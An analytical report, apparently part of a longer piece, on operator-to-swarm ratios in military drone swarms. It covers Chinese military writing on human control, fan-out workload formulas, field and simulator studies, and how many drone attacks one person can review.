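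The need to limit radio transmissions is another reason to delegate. Lv and colleagues point out that a crewed aircraft trying to slip past enemy defences has to keep radio silence to avoid early detection. Its crew therefore cannot send a stream of detailed orders, so even Guo and Ma's manned platforms might have to hand over more control than their commanders would like.

A writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear as AI spread from tactics to strategy. Faster decisions would leave the other side less time to respond, giving both sides more reason to strike first. The writer also warned that false data could mislead the algorithms, and that interactions between several AI systems on one battlefield could make accidents more likely. Armies might adopt such systems anyway, since no great power would risk falling behind. The writer compared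 this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

In Ditter's account, Wu Minwen, a senior colonel and professor at NUDT, lists "algorithmization" among the advantages of swarms, meaning that algorithms and microprocessors take over the processing of large amounts of information. Wu says this gives the swarm abilities beyond those of a human operator, but worries that an opponent could decipher the algorithms. As remedies, Wu proposes encrypting the communications of different subgroups differently and changing the encryption continually, but doesn't propose putting a person back in charge.

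Part of this disagreement is about timing. The 2023 PLA Daily writer judged that unmanned platforms still had little intelligence or autonomy, but also that the crews of manned platforms could not be relied on to control them entirely in a fast and confusing fight. The first judgment is a reason to delegate little for now, as Guo and Ma want to do, and the second is a reason to make drones more autonomous, as Li expects will happen. The two positions conflict only over whether people should still choose the targets once the software is good enough to do so.

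### Do any of these authors give a ratio?

English summaries of the five main works contain categories but no operator-to-swarm ratio. The Chinese originals may include one, but it was not central enough for the summaries to repeat. A general ratio is also unlikely because the categories differ. For example, Zhang Yuantao and co-authors distinguish three kinds of swarm warfare, and a ratio for one would not necessarily hold for the others.

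Other military authors give numbers of drones without numbers of people. Wu writes of swarms of thousands or even tens of thousands of drones, where losing hundreds would not affect the swarm's ability to fight. At CCTV's 1:200, a swarm of 10,000 would need 50 operators, and at 1:96 it would need about 105. Those operators would have to divide the swarm among themselves and avoid giving conflicting orders, a problem that Ditter's account of Wu doesn't mention. A 2021 article on a Chinese drone industry website, which Ditter also cites, claimed that only the United States and China could control hundreds or thousands of drones in a swarm, but it didn't give a number of operators either.

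The research priorities of the time may explain this habit. According to a 2021 article in the Chinese journal *Ship Electronic Engineering*, quoted by Ditter, Chinese swarm research had until then focused mainly on large formations and how to control them, while American researchers had moved on to combat missions. Researchers trying to keep a large formation together have more reason to count aircraft than operators.

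In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?*, Pei and Shi (2026) of the PLA's National Defense University cite an exercise in Sweden in which one soldier controlled an autonomous formation of a hundred drones. They expect others to improve on that ratio. The article appeared about ten days before CCTV reported twice that number for NUDT's test. The Global Times column's figure of eight drones per fighter pilot also came from abroad, from American plans.

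The closest thing to a derivation of an operator-to-swarm ratio comes from control engineering. Lv and colleagues cite research on how the number of drones that need direct control depends on the structure of the swarm's network and the strength of its links. That number does not depend on how many people send the commands.

Lanchester's square law shows another reason an army would want a high ratio. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises a PLA Daily article of 17 March 2026 that applies the law to drone swarms. In Lanchester's model, two forces shoot at each other, and each loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. The strength of a force is *aN*², where *N* is the number of units and *a* is the effectiveness of each one. A force with twice as many units can therefore match an enemy whose units are each four times as effective.

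If *P* operators each control *R* drones, *N* is *P* times *R*, and strength grows with the square of *R*. Raising the ratio from 1:96 to 1:200 with the same number of operators would, in theory, make the force more than four times as strong. But the law assumes that every unit is fighting all the time, and drones that circle while they wait for a decision add nothing to *N*. If attacks need a person's approval, the number of operators may therefore limit the force's strength more than the number of drones does.

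The March article, in McCauley's summary, doesn't make this connection. Its conditions for winning by quantity are low costs, mass production and enough logistics to keep units supplied with drones, but not a supply of operators. The ratios that Chinese sources claim for Chinese swarms therefore still come from state media and the organisations that build the systems.

### Writing since 2025

The view of the human role has changed little in the same March article, published eight days before CCTV's Atlas broadcast. The article presents large numbers of drones as valuable partly because drones don't get tired or suffer stress, but it still reserves strategic judgement, the planning of objectives and the response to sudden developments for people. McCauley notes that many PLA articles on intelligent warfare similarly insist on the human factor, and he questions how much autonomy the PLA will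 allow. He adds that insisting on human control may make its autonomous systems less effective.

The case for delegation has changed just as little. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *有人/无人协同系统关键技术与发展趋势研究* that people find it increasingly hard to cope with intense, fast and complex operations through their own thinking and physical strength alone. Most of them work for the PLA's Information Support Force or its engineering university, and one is at the NUDT school whose researcher described the January test on television. PLA Daily printed the same argument in 2021, without the mention of physical strength.

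Technical papers discuss the operator less. Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) reviewed swarms of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack, in *巡飞集群作战系统关键技术综述*. Their abstract covers perception, joint planning and decision-making, guidance, networking, and the difficulty of running AI with little computing power and poor communications, but it doesn't mention an operator. This is partly because engineers write about the parts they have to build. As a result, the people who know most about the software seldom explain what they expect the operator to do.

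There is some sign that practice is moving closer to Guo and Ma's manned platforms than to Li's autonomous swarms. According to China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, combat units began helping to test methods for teaming crewed aircraft with drones as early as 2024, and a maintainer said that his unit had worked on such a method for the J-20 fighter.

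The March authors leave the task of responding to sudden developments to people, but Chinese engineers have developed little to help them with it. Lv and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on unexpected events in teams of crewed aircraft and drones was badly lacking, although such events are common and greatly affect how well the team fights. They expected AI to help with them eventually. Until it does, the supervisor of a large swarm has to deal with the situations the software handles worst, and a larger swarm is likely to produce more of them.

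## How can one person's order direct a hundred drones?

One person can direct a hundred drones by giving a single order to the whole group and leaving software to work out what each drone should do. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), an interview for a US Army magazine, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that someone who tells each vehicle where to go, then waits to give it another task, can handle only a single-digit number of vehicles. He called the possible size of the group "basically limitless" when the task is given to the group as a whole.

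### A search with 48 drones

A hypothetical mission shows where the difference comes from. An operator sends 48 drones, the load of one Atlas launcher, to search 96 square kilometres for mobile radars. Each drone searches a block of two square kilometres in five parallel strips, which gives it ten turning points. Four drones fail during the 30-minute search. The others find six vehicles that might be radars. Two of the vehicles are radars, and three drones attack each of them.

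If people steer the drones, they choose every turn and also have to change each drone's height or speed, say twice per flight, to keep it clear of the others. If the operator tasks each drone separately, the operator gives it a block and a height, and its autopilot flies the strips. If the operator tasks the group as a whole, four settings are enough: the area, the minimum distance between drones, the type of target and the number of attackers per target.

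| Decision | Steering each drone | Tasking each drone | Tasking the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches where | 48 | 48 | 1 |
| Route | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Spacing | 96 | 48 | 1 |
| Replacing losses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recognising a target | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigning attackers | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Total made by people | 640 | 112 | 4 |

Steering the drones requires a decision every 2.8 seconds for half an hour, so it would take many pilots. Assigning each drone a task requires a decision every 16 seconds on average, but most of those decisions come at the start.

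If 96 drones search twice the area, with losses and discoveries at the same rate, the totals become 1,280, 224 and 4. Only the total with the group order does not grow.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes this growth in the notation computer scientists use for how the work in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. If an operator must attend to each of *n* robots, the work grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). In the invented mission, steering takes about 13 decisions per drone and tasking takes about 2, so both are O(*n*). Drawing a search area on a map is O(1), meaning that the number of actions stays the same however many robots there are. This holds only if the robots can manage their own interactions, such as avoiding collisions.

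If the drones can't be controlled independently, the operator's work may grow faster than the number of drones. Kolling and colleagues give the example of an operator controlling several robots that push a box together, where moving one robot affects what the others must do. Keeping drones apart in a crowded sky can have the same effect. A group of 48 drones has 1,128 pairs that might collide, and a group of 96 has 4,560, so two adjustments per drone is optimistic for manual steering.

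The operator's work can still grow under a group order. If the operator looks at each of the six suspect vehicles before the swarm treats it as a radar, the total rises from 4 decisions to 10. The added work depends on how much the swarm finds, so doubling both the drones and the area would bring the total to 16, while doubling only the drones would leave it at 10. Kolling and colleagues also point out that effort rises again when the operator has to divide the swarm. Six groups of eight drones, each group with its own four settings, would need 24 decisions.

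### Where the other decisions go

Software makes most of the decisions in the invented mission. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists formation, spacing, flight paths, task distribution and target identification among the jobs that algorithms do in a swarm. In one arrangement it describes, a person chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack, and the swarm chooses which drones attack by criteria such as distance and payload.

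An auction is one way to make such choices. Suppose drone 17 fails halfway through its block. Its neighbours stop receiving its messages, and each calculates a score for how hard it would be to finish the block, given its distance, its battery and the ground it still has to search. They exchange these scores as bids, and the drone with the lowest bid takes the job. The operator doesn't have to do anything and may not notice.

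*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method in which the user marks regions of interest on a tablet instead of providing a list of blocks. Software turns the marks into a map showing what share of the swarm's time each place should get. Each drone then keeps choosing movements that bring the swarm closer to those shares. In the invented mission, 48 drones flying for half an hour provide 24 hours of total flight time. If the operator gives a village half the weight, the swarm should spend about 12 of those hours over it.

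The researchers tried this method in field tests for OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They argued that a user would not need to manage each machine constantly, but they had not yet shown that this saves attention. They still planned to test the mental load on a user doing another task at the same time.

Engineers make some of the decisions long before the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of ordering a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Such orders had worked in tests by 2020, but only because programmers had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". Similarly, an operator who selects "mobile radar" from a menu relies on how someone else earlier defined what a mobile radar looks like.

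Mission planners also have to specify where the swarm can fly, rather than each drone's path. When the US Air Force began testing its swarm of 103 Perdix drones, someone asked for a flight plan for each one. This was impossible because the drones chose their paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" that the swarm must stay inside. A box for 103 drones takes no more work to draw than a box for ten, but it gives less information about where each drone will be than flight plans do.

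The operator's colleagues make other decisions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles that its team settled on during five large field experiments for OFFSET. A commander followed the situation without commanding the swarm directly. The swarm operator turned the mission plan into swarm tactics, reported what the swarm found and recommended changes. The other three roles were health engineer, field operations officer and support staff. The operator's single order therefore came after other people had planned the mission, while the field staff handled launches, recovery and repairs.

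### Four ways for drones to coordinate

Chen and Stewart found little about swarm command in authoritative Chinese texts, so they borrow Scharre's four models of coordination, which run from the most centralised to the least (*Commanding the Swarm*, 2015). In centralised control, drones send information to one planner, which gives each of them a task. In hierarchical control, squad leaders direct the drones and answer to a higher level. In coordination by consensus, drones vote or hold auctions. In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to what the others do, as birds in a flock do.

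| Model | What it asks of the operator |
|---|---|
| Centralized | Give the planner a fairly detailed order, and a new one when the plan no longer fits |
| Hierarchical | Set the overall goal, or give an order to each squad leader |
| By consensus | Set the goal and limits, and let the drones divide the work |
| Emergent | Choose simple rules in advance, and expect group behaviour that is hard to predict |

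A single order can start the mission under all four models, so a ratio of 1:96 doesn't show which one a swarm uses. The models differ in how easily the operator can predict or change what the swarm does next. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge centralized control more predictable, since a person gives more specific orders and they pass through only one controller. But it may need more frequent orders, and losing the controller can disable the swarm unless another drone takes over. Designers could, for instance, have the drone with the lowest tail number take over.

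Hierarchical control avoids dependence on one machine, but orders take longer to reach every drone as the swarm grows. Swarms without a leader tolerate losses better and need less direction, but they may behave in ways the operator does not foresee.

Chinese descriptions of the recent swarms fit the less centralised models. Xiang told CCTV that the drones negotiate with one another, which resembles consensus, and the CETC institute's definition refers to "collective emergence", which is closer to emergent coordination. Both are brief public remarks, and a real swarm can combine models, for example by using auctions to assign targets and a leader to set the route. If the remarks are accurate, these swarms are easy to give orders to but comparatively hard to predict.

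### The radio limit and the attention limit

An order to the group still has to reach the drones, and their reports have to come back. The radio limit is the number of drones a station can exchange enough data with, and the attention limit is the number of drones or events a person can follow well enough to act on.

A Chinese data link built for firing ranges lets one ground station control more drones by radio, without affecting how many one operator can attend to. Crews testing air-defence weapons need several target drones in the air at once, and a separate ground station for each would be expensive. *“One-Station, Multi-Drone-Aircraft” Drone Measurement and Control System Based on TDMA* (Yang, Xiao and Zhang, 2020) describes a system with one radio on the ground and one on each drone. The radios take turns to transmit, a method called time-division multiple access (TDMA). Flight tests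 showed that the design was feasible.

As an invented example, if each turn lasts 20 milliseconds, one turn for each of 48 drones and two for the ground station fill a one-second cycle. With 96 drones, the cycle takes almost two seconds, so each drone reports about half as often. Engineers can avoid this by adding a second channel or shortening the messages.

A second channel doesn't help the operator read reports any faster. If the operator needs two seconds to read a report, one round of 48 reports takes 96 seconds, and the drones send about 4,600 more reports in that time. The name "one station, multiple drones" describes the equipment, not the operator-to-swarm ratio. The drones in this case were also targets for other people's weapons, so the operator didn't have to work out what the drones had found.

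Sending the operator more data may not help. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a simulated swarm in a foraging task. Some saw the position of only one robot at a time, some saw the swarm's estimated centre and average heading, and some saw every robot's position. People who saw only the centre and heading did as well as those who saw every robot.

This result supports having one operator direct many drones when the task is to move them as a group. It is less reassuring for armed drones, because an average can hide a large error by a single drone. If one of 48 drones strays 4.8 kilometres, the centre of the swarm moves by only 100 metres.

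The operator also has to understand how the swarm will respond. In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose whether to tell a simulated swarm to spread out or gather, to cover as much ground as possible. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent after 50 trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People can evidently learn to predict a swarm, but they still made mistakes with only two options. Timing matters too, since a swarm sometimes reaches a new formation sooner if the operator waits before ordering it.

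An operator's mental effort may rise with the size of the swarm even when the number of orders stays the same. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which larger swarms seemed more difficult and demanding, even when people only watched them. In the paper's own experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload.

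When the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, viewers were less accurate than when its size stayed the same. After it shrank by two, they tended to report a higher workload than was normal for a swarm of that size. A swarm of attack drones shrinks as its members hit their targets, so its operator's workload may not feel lighter immediately. However, the viewers were members of the public recruited online, and software could have flagged the missing drone for them. Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

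Moving decisions onto the drones reduces the load on the radio and the number of orders. Scharre notes that central planning requires a high-capacity link, while voting and auctions can work with a weaker one and emergent coordination can work with no direct communication. But moving decisions onto the drones can also leave the operator with less information about why the swarm did something. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that operators who leave autonomous machines alone for longer may lose track of the situation and become complacent.

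### A Chinese design for the operator's screen

In *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software*, Wang Yuexing, Zhou and colleagues (2024) worked on a console to replace drone-control systems that they considered inflexible and too specialised. They collected requirements and suggestions from earlier research and from semi-structured interviews with experts, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. They then drew a low-fidelity prototype, a set of draft screens for trying out a design before anyone builds the full software.

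The main feature Wang and colleagues added is a planning structure for large swarms of different kinds of drones. A group order is harder to carry out with a mixed swarm. If only 12 of the 48 drones in the invented mission carried warheads, the software would have to spread those 12 across the area so that some were always near a possible target. Otherwise, the swarm would have to be divided by hand by the operator, whose workload would start to grow again. Wang and colleagues also added an AI module that helps prevent mistakes.

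On these screens, an operator can see the swarm software's status, progress through a multi-step procedure, and warnings in an alarm bar. The operator mainly decides how to set up and adjust the plan. The layout is fixed, and the operator can't choose how much or what kind of information appears.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with a heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers check an interface against a list of design principles. Overall satisfaction was 89 per cent, a good result for a draft. The figure measures what reviewers thought of the screens, not whether an operator could control a swarm with them, so it provides no evidence for a ratio of 1:96 or any other.

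The visibility of alarms scored 3.67, probably out of five, and was the only problem rated as moderate. The reviewers found that the size, colour and position of warnings could be better, and suggested adding sound. Control over the information shown scored 4. Layout and error prevention each scored 4.17. The reviewers complained that the AI module and the alarm bar were almost the only protection against mistakes and were not prominent enough. They recommended that the software block a wrong setting before it takes effect, for example by disabling the button.

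Weak alarms are a serious fault in a design for large swarms, because an operator who has tasked a group depends on the software to point out problems. Better alarms would help only partly, because software can warn only of problems it detects. In the invented search, the software would raise an alarm for a failed drone but not for a bus it had confidently identified as a radar.

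## How many drones can one person supervise?

The number depends mainly on how often each drone needs help and how long the help takes. Researchers who study robot control use both to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. They developed it for robots that act independently, so it fits some groups of drones better than others.

### The fan-out formula

A drone can fly usefully on its own for a while before it needs a person, perhaps because it has finished its search or met an obstacle. This is its neglect time, *NT*. The operator then spends an interaction time, *IT*, understanding the problem and giving a new order. Each drone goes through a cycle that lasts *NT* + *IT* and occupies the operator for *IT*. The number of drones whose turns fit into one cycle is:

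fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the cycle lasts 100 seconds, so one person can handle 10 drones, attending to one while the other nine fly alone.

This works only if the drones need help at evenly spaced moments and the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that drones spend waiting, *WT*:

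fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the same operator can handle only 90 / 30 + 1 = 4 drones.

The revised formula tends to give a low number because it counts the time a drone waits while the operator is doing useful work on other drones. If a commander doesn't mind each drone circling for 20 seconds, one operator could in principle supervise 12, since each needs 10 seconds of the operator's time in every 120. The formula fits better when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

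The formula also works backwards, from a ratio to the time each drone must manage alone.

| Drones per person | Attention each time | Waiting | Time each drone must fly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | None | 90 seconds |
| 4 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 96 | 10 seconds | None | About 16 minutes |
| 96 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | About 48 minutes |

At CCTV's 1:96, a drone that needs individual attention more than once every 16 minutes is already too demanding, even with no waiting.

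Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. With more robots, the operator takes longer to choose and has more situations to remember. If every drone on the screen adds half a second to the original 10 seconds of attention each drone needs, the operator who could handle 10 drones can handle only seven, even without any waiting.

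Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time is hard to measure. At first, they placed simulated robots at random, gave each one a goal and timed how long it kept making progress. These times were too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often didn't trust it to solve small problems. A ratio that engineers calculate from a drone's design could be too high for the same reason.

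A more direct method is to keep adding robots until another one no longer increases the work the person gets done. Olsen and Wood objected that this requires many trials for each group size, and proposed a shortcut. They gave each person more robots than one person could use and counted how many were active on average.

### How much waiting reduced the prediction

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the person changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

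Three participants used each of four versions of the software. One version listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This is called management by exception, because the person steps in only when something looks wrong.

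In the busier sessions, including waiting time in the estimate lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest under management by exception. Automation therefore helped, but people still missed drones that needed a new plan.

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63 per cent of it in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. The average wait was 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for queues. Faster controls would shorten the queues but do little about problems the operator hasn't noticed.

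People using the software that suggested changes unexpectedly became so absorbed in smoothing out the schedule that they neglected the drones. A console for a large swarm could cause the same problem if it keeps offering the operator small improvements to the plan.

Each version had only three participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which may have made problems easier to miss. The experiment is better evidence that inattention limits capacity than that one person can supervise any particular number of drones.

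### When a swarm takes orders as one unit

The main objection to applying the fan-out formula to a swarm is that it assumes the drones are independent. Each of Cummings and Mitchell's four drones had its own targets and timetable, but an operator can give a whole swarm one order.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one such system, which is much like the tablet method in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*. The user draws a pattern for a group of ground robots, watches their progress and then draws the next pattern. Drawing a pattern and checking the result is a single interaction, however many robots take part.

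The formula still applies here, but it counts swarms instead of drones. If a swarm can work alone for 90 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to give it the next order, one person could handle 10 swarms. Each might contain five drones or 50, so the formula sets no limit on the number of drones per person.

However, drones still break down, get stuck and report odd things one at a time. Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of individual help every half hour. A swarm of 100 would need 2,000 seconds of help in each 1,800-second period, which is more than one person can give. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, one person could supervise at most 63 drones in this example. The objection therefore holds only if individual problems are rare or software handles nearly all of them.

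### A field test with 100 robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) tested this outdoors. They studied one team at the last field exercise of OFFSET, DARPA's swarm programme, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The team's swarm combined small quadcopters with wheeled robots. On the main test days, it had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

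The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The team had prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football.

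The researchers estimated workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. They counted 60 or more as overload. About 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 recorded shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on a realistic mission.

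That conclusion supports the case for group orders, but the test involved only two commanders, both unusually well prepared. They had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other staff changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on orders. At times, a team leader told the commander what to do.

The workload measure also had a serious gap because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. For visual workload, the researchers instead used a fixed average from a computer model. Watching many drones is largely visual work, and a fixed value cannot rise as the screen fills up. The model and the overload threshold came from an earlier experiment in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Stress, on the other hand, may have made the estimates too high by raising the commanders' heart rate and breathing. The commanders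 rated their own workload at 33 on average, against an average estimate of 47. The 3 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide.

Changes in workload during a shift are more informative. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving in front of visitors. The share of workload estimates showing overload rose to 16 per cent during the visit and fell to about 5 per cent afterwards. Vehicles had blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander was giving extra orders to free them. The highest workload reading of the exercise came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been "neutralized", the exercise's term for knocked out.

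The next day, the longest spell of overload came during a network failure, when the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. The commander's load was lower later in the same shift, with more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Simulated vehicles couldn't block one another, which made the larger group easier to run.

Workload also rose when the commanders had to choose particular vehicles, because a group order saved work only when they could trust the software's choice. The software sometimes assigned real and simulated quadcopters to the same task. Once, a commander had orders to launch only simulated ones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. The commander had to select vehicles one by one and described feeling "red lined".

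The largest swarm of the exercise is not evidence for a higher ratio, because two commanders divided the area between them. For that final shift, the team set out 140 real vehicles and later added 50 simulated ones. The researchers recorded only one commander's workload, which never reached overload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how another OFFSET team used the exercise to test whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

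### Delivery drones and changing swarms

A later study, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), addressed some of these weaknesses. The researchers worked with the drone delivery company Wing and tested six of its certified pilots in a simulator. This time, they could track the pilots' eyes. Each pilot spent one hour with about 30 drones in the air and another with many more, up to 96.

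The number of drones made no significant difference to overall workload, which generally stayed in the normal range. The researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both conditions, with an average workload of 92 for the larger fleet against an overload threshold of 60. The same modelling tool supplied the visual workload in the OFFSET study, which is another reason to treat that study's totals with caution.

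The pilots could supervise up to 96 drones partly because they had little to do for any individual drone and didn't need to look at each one. Their main task was to watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather and to decide whether to pause the whole delivery system. With the larger fleet, the share of their glances that went to the display of Wing's drones fell from 23 to 19 per cent, while the share that went to the display of crewed aircraft rose from 44 to 54 per cent.

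Adams and colleagues wrote that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong for a test of six people, all employed by the company whose system they were testing. Every pilot also flew the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the extra load. The study shows that a high ratio is manageable when the drones are reliable, the airspace is friendly and one command can pause everything.

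Even then, the pilots missed things. The weather report changed about two minutes into the last task, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. When the researchers questioned them more than two minutes later, a few still hadn't, probably because they hadn't noticed the change. Cummings and Mitchell had found that this kind of waiting, which has nothing to do with steering drones, did the most harm.

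The 2026 clip-watching experiments by Hunt and colleagues looked at what happens when the size of a swarm changes. When a swarm grew by two or four drones between clips, people generally found it no harder than a swarm that had stayed the same size, and sometimes easier. This advantage disappeared with jumps of eight or more. Several viewers described sudden increases as stressful or said that they had panicked.

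An operator might therefore cope better with drones that join one at a time than with a second wave all at once. But the largest swarm in the experiments had 24 drones, and the viewers gave no orders. Software could announce the new arrivals to a real operator and show them as one symbol.

Hunt and colleagues add that such summary displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual drones to diagnose faults. They consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all tasks, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. The 2026 experiments therefore neither confirm nor rule out a ratio of 1:96.

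### Chinese experiments and test standards

Chinese engineers have measured how operators perform with several drones, but with far fewer drones than state television has cited. In 2018, engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, reported testing a console that combined touch, hand gestures and speech at the company's computing institute in Xi'an. Ten adults trained for two hours, then guided simulated drones around bad weather, no-fly zones and moving objects. The engineers compared the combined controls with each type alone.

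| Drones | Reaction time, touch only | Reaction time, combined | Accuracy, touch only | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 95.75% | 93.20% |
| 2 | 2.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 93.15% | 91.86% |
| 3 | 3.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 91.50% | 90.24% |
| 4 | 4.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 89.01% | 89.85% |

With one drone, touch alone was faster and more accurate than the combined controls. With four, the combined controls were a third faster and had almost the same accuracy. The engineers concluded that one person could control more than four drones at a time, but they published no figures for more than four.

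Both kinds of control became slower and less accurate as the number of drones grew. With the combined controls, each extra drone added almost half a second to the reaction time. If that rate held, the reaction time with 96 drones would be about 46 seconds. Nobody would design a large swarm this way, so the test is weak evidence about Atlas, but it illustrates why better controls alone cannot take an operator from four drones to 96.

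Wang Yuexing and colleagues' 2024 work on a console for large swarms doesn't show how many drones one person can supervise, because they tested only draft screens and did not measure an operator's workload.

Proposals for testing swarms also cover the operator only briefly. He, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm*, drew up a framework of standards at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment. They class a swarm of 64 to 256 drones as medium-sized, a range that includes both of CCTV's ratios. Their command-and-control tests include both interaction and coordination between people and the swarm. They don't specify how to measure either one, such as by workload, reaction time or missed alarms, and they set no pass mark.

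This may be because the framework is still an outline. He and his colleagues want technical standards to have measurable requirements, so a later version could include requirements for operators. They also describe a flight-test system that records each drone's position and movements and lets a person call back a single drone in an emergency. If engineers also recorded when a fault began and when the operator responded, they could calculate the waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula.

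The older indicators that Zhao and colleagues collected have a similar gap. The only one that directly concerns people is the number of personnel taking part. The list includes "situational awareness", but uses it to mean how completely, accurately and quickly the swarm detects and tracks targets. In research on operators, the term means a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. A swarm could therefore score full marks on this indicator even if its operator didn't know what it was tracking.

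A Chinese swarm could therefore pass every test on these lists without anyone finding out how many drones its operator can supervise. The armed forces may have stricter tests that they don't publish.

### What counted as success

These experiments measured whether people could keep a mission going, not whether they could judge if a target was lawful, for example by telling a fighter from a civilian.

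In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the drones fired weapons, and people using the most automated software were responsible for deciding whether each shot was appropriate. The rules of engagement required only that the drone be at its assigned target, armed and on time. The researchers measured delays but did not report whether people vetoed the right shots.

The fan-out formula can predict a higher capacity for a system that lets drones fire on targets nobody has checked. If a drone has to wait for permission to fire, an operator who isn't looking adds to the waiting time and lowers the predicted capacity. If the drone fires by itself after 30 seconds, the same lapse causes no delay, so the predicted capacity is higher.

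In the OFFSET exercise, printed tags on walls and boxes stood for fighters, civilians, explosives and other things. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its number in a table to identify what it stood for, so the commander never had to decide whether someone was a fighter or a civilian.

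## Does a person review each attack?

An operator-to-swarm ratio doesn't show whether a person reviews each attack, because it is only the number of drones per operator, while a reviewer's work depends on the number of targets and the time available.

### How many attacks one person can review

Suppose *N* engagements fall within a time *T*, and each engagement review takes a time *r*. The most that one person can review, working without a break, is:

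reviews = *T* / *r*

If *N* is larger than this, the remaining attacks have to wait or go ahead without a review.

If each review takes 30 seconds, one person can review 20 targets in 10 minutes. That is about a fifth of the total if 96 drones each attack a separate target. If the same drones attack eight targets, with 12 drones on each, the person can review all eight in four minutes.

| Targets for 96 drones | Drones per target | Share one person can review in 10 minutes | Time per review if one person reviews them all |
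|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 21% | About 6 seconds |
| 48 | 2 | 42% | 12.5 seconds |
| 24 | 4 | 83% | 25 seconds |
| 8 | 12 | 100% | 75 seconds |

A larger swarm can be easier to review than a smaller one if more of its drones attack each target. Two hundred drones that attack in groups of eight have 25 targets, and one person can review 20 of those in 10 minutes. Ninety-six drones that attack in pairs have 48 targets, and the same person can review fewer than half of them in that time.

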